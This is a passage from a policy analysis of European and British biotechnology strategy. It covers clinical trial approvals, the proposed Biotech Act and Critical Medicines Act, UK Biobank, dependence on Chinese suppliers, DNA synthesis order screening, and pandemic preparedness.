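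Europe's share of clinical trials has also fallen. Between 2013 and 2023, the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein went from 22 to 12 per cent of the world's commercial trials, while China went from 5 to 18 per cent. The Chinese trials didn't all move from Europe, but European approval is slow. It takes an average of 113 days for a trial that spans several EU countries, while most competing regions decide within 60. Matching that speed would save about five months over three rounds of trials. This is a small saving when trials can take about eight years, but a start-up with a year's cash left will probably run its trial wherever it can begin soonest.

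### The proposed Biotech Act

The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act in December 2025. It would speed up clinical trial approvals, give important projects priority for permits, and help laboratories and hospitals turn their records into data that AI can use. It would also set up an investment scheme with the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender.

The EU's likely funding for biotechnology looks small next to the gap between American and European venture capital, which has averaged about €18 billion a year. *European Biotech Act*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, says a contribution is expected from a €20.4 billion fund for 2028 to 2034, which governments haven't yet agreed. The fund would average €2.9 billion a year, and biotechnology would have to share it with health and agriculture.

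The Commission also wants to give some new biotechnology medicines an extra year of protection from competitors. Health ministers were divided over the proposal in June, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026). If a drug earns €1 billion a year in the EU and competition would cut that by 30 per cent, the extra year costs health services €300 million. The company gets this money for a successful drug, often more than ten years after it most needed cash.

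None of this is law yet. On 16 June 2026, ministers agreed their position on a companion directive covering engineered microbes and the processing of organs, but only held a first debate on the main act, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

GM microbes are contentious because they multiply, swap genes with other species and can't be recalled. The Commission proposed a faster approval route for those it considers low-risk, and less monitoring after release. According to *GM microbes* (2026), by the campaign group Save Our Seeds, the Parliament voted in November to narrow the fast route, keep the monitoring and let each country ban microbes that the EU had approved. National bans would reassure cautious countries but split up the single market that the act is supposed to help companies use. Negotiators scheduled their first meeting for 7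 December.

In June the European Parliament adopted easier rules for gene-edited crops (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). The European Commission plans a second Biotech Act for other uses of biotechnology, such as making chemicals and materials. Denmark, the Netherlands and five other countries pressed for it in February (Council of the European Union, *An integral EU Biotech Act II for a competitive Europe*, 2026).

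### Paying more for secure medicines

The Critical Medicines Act deals with the dependence on Chinese ingredients. The Commission proposed it in March 2025, and governments and the Parliament reached a political agreement on 11 May 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas expected the final text towards the end of 2026, after formal approval.

The act would change how public bodies buy medicines. At present, a hospital group can buy the cheapest antibiotic. Buyers of critical medicines would have to support varied and reliable sources, and they would face stronger duties where supply depends heavily on one or a few non-EU countries, according to ESWI's *European Commission welcomes political agreement on Critical Medicines Act* (2026).

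This could give a plant like Sandoz's in Austria, or a new one, customers who won't leave when Chinese producers cut their prices. A country that now spends €50 million a year on an antibiotic would spend €10 million more if it paid 40 per cent extra for half of its supply. That is cheap insurance for a rich country, but national health budgets would have to cover it even in the many years when nothing went wrong.

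Sharing medicines in an emergency would remain voluntary, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes critical medicines deal to tackle shortages across member states* (2026). So a country with a large stockpile could refuse to help its neighbours during a shortage. The EU could also form supply alliances with Britain or Switzerland, which would suit Britain because it is too small to make every ingredient.

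On 25 November the European Parliament approved a separate reform of the EU's medicines rules that also aims to prevent shortages, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026).

### Britain's plans, data and stake in Isomorphic Labs

Britain's life sciences plan, published in July 2025, aims to make the country's industry the world's third largest by 2035, behind those of the United States and China. It promises up to £520 million to attract factories and up to £600 million, partly from the Wellcome Trust, for a single service that gives researchers access to health data. It also aims to cut the time it takes to start a clinical trial from more than 250 days to no more than 150.

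Britain is a small market for medicines, and drug companies have used this to press it for higher prices. In September 2025, the American company Merck abandoned a £1 billion research centre in London and complained that Britain undervalued new medicines. That December, under threat of American tariffs, the government agreed that the National Health Service (NHS) would pay 25 per cent more for new medicines. In return, the United States promised to exempt British medicines from the tariffs. The deal may keep some laboratories in Britain, but the NHS will have less to spend on other care.

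The government has also promised £2 billion over ten years for engineering biology, which means designing living things through repeated rounds of building and testing. *Dame Angela McLean's speech at the Royal Institution* (McLean, 2025), which draws on her time as the government's chief scientific adviser, gives the example of researchers in Edinburgh who use bacteria to recover manganese and cobalt from old car batteries. At a large enough scale, this could reduce Britain's need for imported minerals. McLean thought the field was short of people trained in both biology and engineering.

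UK Biobank is probably Britain's most unusual asset in biotechnology. It holds the genomes, health records and blood samples of about half a million volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010. Because researchers have followed the volunteers for so long, they can look for signs in the blood that appeared years before an illness. In 2025, fourteen drug companies began paying to measure thousands of proteins in these samples, in return for early access to the results.

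Scientists from any country can apply to use UK Biobank. *The Guardian* reported in 2025 that about one in five successful applications came from China, which restricts foreign access to its own genetic data. Britain could demand equal access in return, but the volunteers gave their data for health research, and some might withdraw if it were used as leverage. Excluding Chinese scientists would also mean fewer discoveries that could help British patients. UK Biobank now has most researchers analyse the data on its own platform instead of downloading it, which makes copying harder and lets Britain end access later.

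The government's stake in Isomorphic Labs, which uses successors to AlphaFold to design drugs, is harder to assess. The company raised $600 million from outside investors in March 2025, nearly as much as the Sovereign AI Unit's entire budget, so it could probably have managed without public money. Taxpayers will share in any profits, but the unit can't afford to buy control of the company, whose partners include the American drugmaker Eli Lilly. If the aim is to keep the work in Britain, conditions on jobs and headquarters, like those Canada set for Cohere, would do more than a small shareholding.

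### Chinese suppliers and investors

Neither Britain nor the EU has an equivalent of the BIOSECURE Act, the American law against buying from certain Chinese biotechnology companies. The EU's Critical Medicines Act addresses dependence on any country, though for antibiotics the dependence is mostly on China.

The EU has gone further with medical devices. In June 2025 it barred Chinese companies from public contracts worth more than €5 million, because China had discriminated against European ones. China retaliated within weeks with a similar ban on European companies, but exempted those with factories in China. The EU's ban protects European manufacturers at home, but China's retaliation reduces their sales in a very large market.

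The UK and EU member states can also block takeovers. In the UK, anyone who wants to buy more than a quarter of a company in certain areas of synthetic biology must get government approval first. EU members have their own rules and share information about sensitive deals. These powers don't cover ordinary licensing deals, in which a European company buys the rights to a Chinese drug.

A European version of BIOSECURE would add to the strain on small companies that rely on contractors, and it would threaten jobs in Europe. WuXi Biologics, for example, has a large plant in Dundalk, Ireland. If Europe did nothing, however, its dependence on Chinese contractors would probably grow.

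Some European companies may have to replace Chinese suppliers to keep their contracts with American federal agencies. European contract manufacturers such as Lonza in Switzerland could win some of this business. Helping these manufacturers expand would take years, but it would reduce Europe's dependence on China without provoking Chinese retaliation.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biosecurity is a promising field for European rules because European companies and laboratories make up a large part of the market for custom DNA. Scientists order this DNA online, and suppliers make and post it. Suppliers can screen each order by comparing it with the genetic sequences of dangerous germs and toxins and checking that the customer is a genuine researcher. If something looks wrong, staff ask what the DNA is for, and the supplier can refuse the order or report it. Screening is useful however much AI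 helps with the design, because it happens before the supplier turns the design into physical material.

EU law doesn't require DNA suppliers to screen orders. Some do so voluntarily, but they bear the cost while everyone shares the benefit, so a competitor can save money by screening less. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the Biotech Act would make screening compulsory and extend it to benchtop machines, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

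Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and researchers to buy from suppliers that do, but it has no legal force. In the United States, a 2024 framework required scientists with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares these three approaches. It estimates that the EU would gain net benefits of €193 million a year from voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion from a condition on research grants, and €4.6 billion from a law that applies to everyone. The law would prevent about €6 of harm for every €1 it cost, which implies costs of a little under €1 billion a year, mainly from checks and delayed research.

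The amounts depend on how likely a disaster is and how many people it would kill, and nobody knows either number well. The work also received money from Sentinel Bio, a fund that campaigns against pandemic risks. The ranking of the three approaches is more convincing than the amounts, because a rule that covers only some buyers leaves the others free to use a careless supplier. RAND Europe finds that the EU would gain about 50 per cent more if other countries adopted screening too.

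### An agreement among supplier countries

Hague suggests starting with the few countries where most DNA synthesis providers are located. He counts 1,023 providers, 660 of them in nine countries.

| Location | Companies | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 255 | 25% |
| China | 135 | 13% |
| Germany, Spain, France and Italy | 127 | 12% |
| India and Turkey | 94 | 9% |
| United Kingdom | 49 | 5% |
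| All other countries | 363 | 35% |

More than a third of the companies would therefore be outside the agreement. Their share of sales is smaller than that, since three large suppliers dominate the market, but their number is a better guide to the remaining danger because someone planning an attack needs only one willing supplier.

The nine countries could reduce the problem by regulating buyers as well. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2025) proposed that British laboratories and companies should have to buy from suppliers that screen. If all nine countries did this, a supplier in a tenth country would have to start screening or lose most of its legitimate customers. The rule wouldn't stop a criminal who ignored it, but it would leave fewer suppliers willing to sell without checks. The Biotech Act would also cover suppliers in the EU's other 23 members, some of which are in the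 last row of the table.

Hague rejects arms control treaties without verification, so his own proposal should meet the same standard. It has a fair chance of doing so, because inspectors could place harmless test orders and see whether a supplier noticed them, which is much easier than finding a secret weapons laboratory. The agreement would do little to constrain governments, which can make their own DNA, but every government has reason to fear a small group starting an epidemic, so China and the United States could both gain from joining even while they compete over medicines. Getting China, India and Turkey to accept foreign test orders would still be difficult.

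Britain and the EU can act without waiting for the other countries. If both passed compatible laws, a supplier could meet them with one set of checks, and large suppliers that sell worldwide might find it simplest to use those checks everywhere.

### Finding outbreaks early and making vaccines

Screening can't stop natural outbreaks, so countries also need to notice a new disease quickly. One method is to collect wastewater from aircraft and airports and read all the genetic material in it. Unlike a test for a particular virus, this can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. Blair and Hague estimated that a pilot at three British airports would cost about £6 million a year for 30,000 samples, or £200 each.

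Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, a country that acts 15 days earlier faces an eighth as many cases. Blair and Hague cite a government estimate that the chance of a catastrophic pandemic within five years is between 5 and 25 per cent, and they say covid-19 cost Britain at least £310 billion. Even a 5 per cent chance of a loss that size is an expected loss of about £15.5 billion. Five years of the airport scheme would cost £30 million, so it would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by 0.2 per cent. That would require ministers to act on an uncertain warning, which they may be reluctant to do.

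The Council of the European Union's text of the Biotech Act would support projects for an "EU Biothreat Radar" and speed up trials during a health emergency. Governments could also count some spending on biological defence towards their defence targets, which might make this work easier to fund.

Countries need somewhere to make vaccines, because even allies may hold theirs back. In March 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 covid-19 vaccine doses to Australia. The EU has since agreed to pay several manufacturers up to €160 million a year to keep enough capacity ready to make 325 million doses a year. That is less than one dose for each person in the EU, though other European factories could make more.

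Britain sold its unfinished public vaccine centre in 2022 and instead made a ten-year agreement with the American company Moderna. Moderna's factory in Oxfordshire can make up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic, more than three for each person in Britain. Because the factory is in Britain, the US government can't simply stop its vaccines at the border, but it may still need imported ingredients. It also makes only mRNA vaccines, which may not work against every disease. Blair and Hague suggested adding flexible "lab hotels" that make other products in normal times, so that their staff and machines are ready in an emergency.

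The American withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO), which took effect in January 2026, makes all this harder. The United States had given the WHO about $640 million a year. China has promised an extra $500 million over five years. This averages $100 million a year, less than a sixth of the American contribution, but it can still gain China influence. Hague doubts that European countries can fill the rest of the gap while also spending more on defence.

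Middle powers could do more about the loss of information. The WHO's flu network includes laboratories in more than 120 countries, which share samples so that scientists can choose the strains for each year's vaccine. The Francis Crick Institute in London is one of its main reference centres. Blair and Hague proposed a direct agreement between Britain and Washington to keep exchanging samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. This would be especially useful because bird flu has spread among American cattle and infected some farm workers. If the agreement allowed it, Britain could share what it learned with the rest of the network. Otherwise, countries without their own arrangement with Washington could be the last to learn that the virus had changed.
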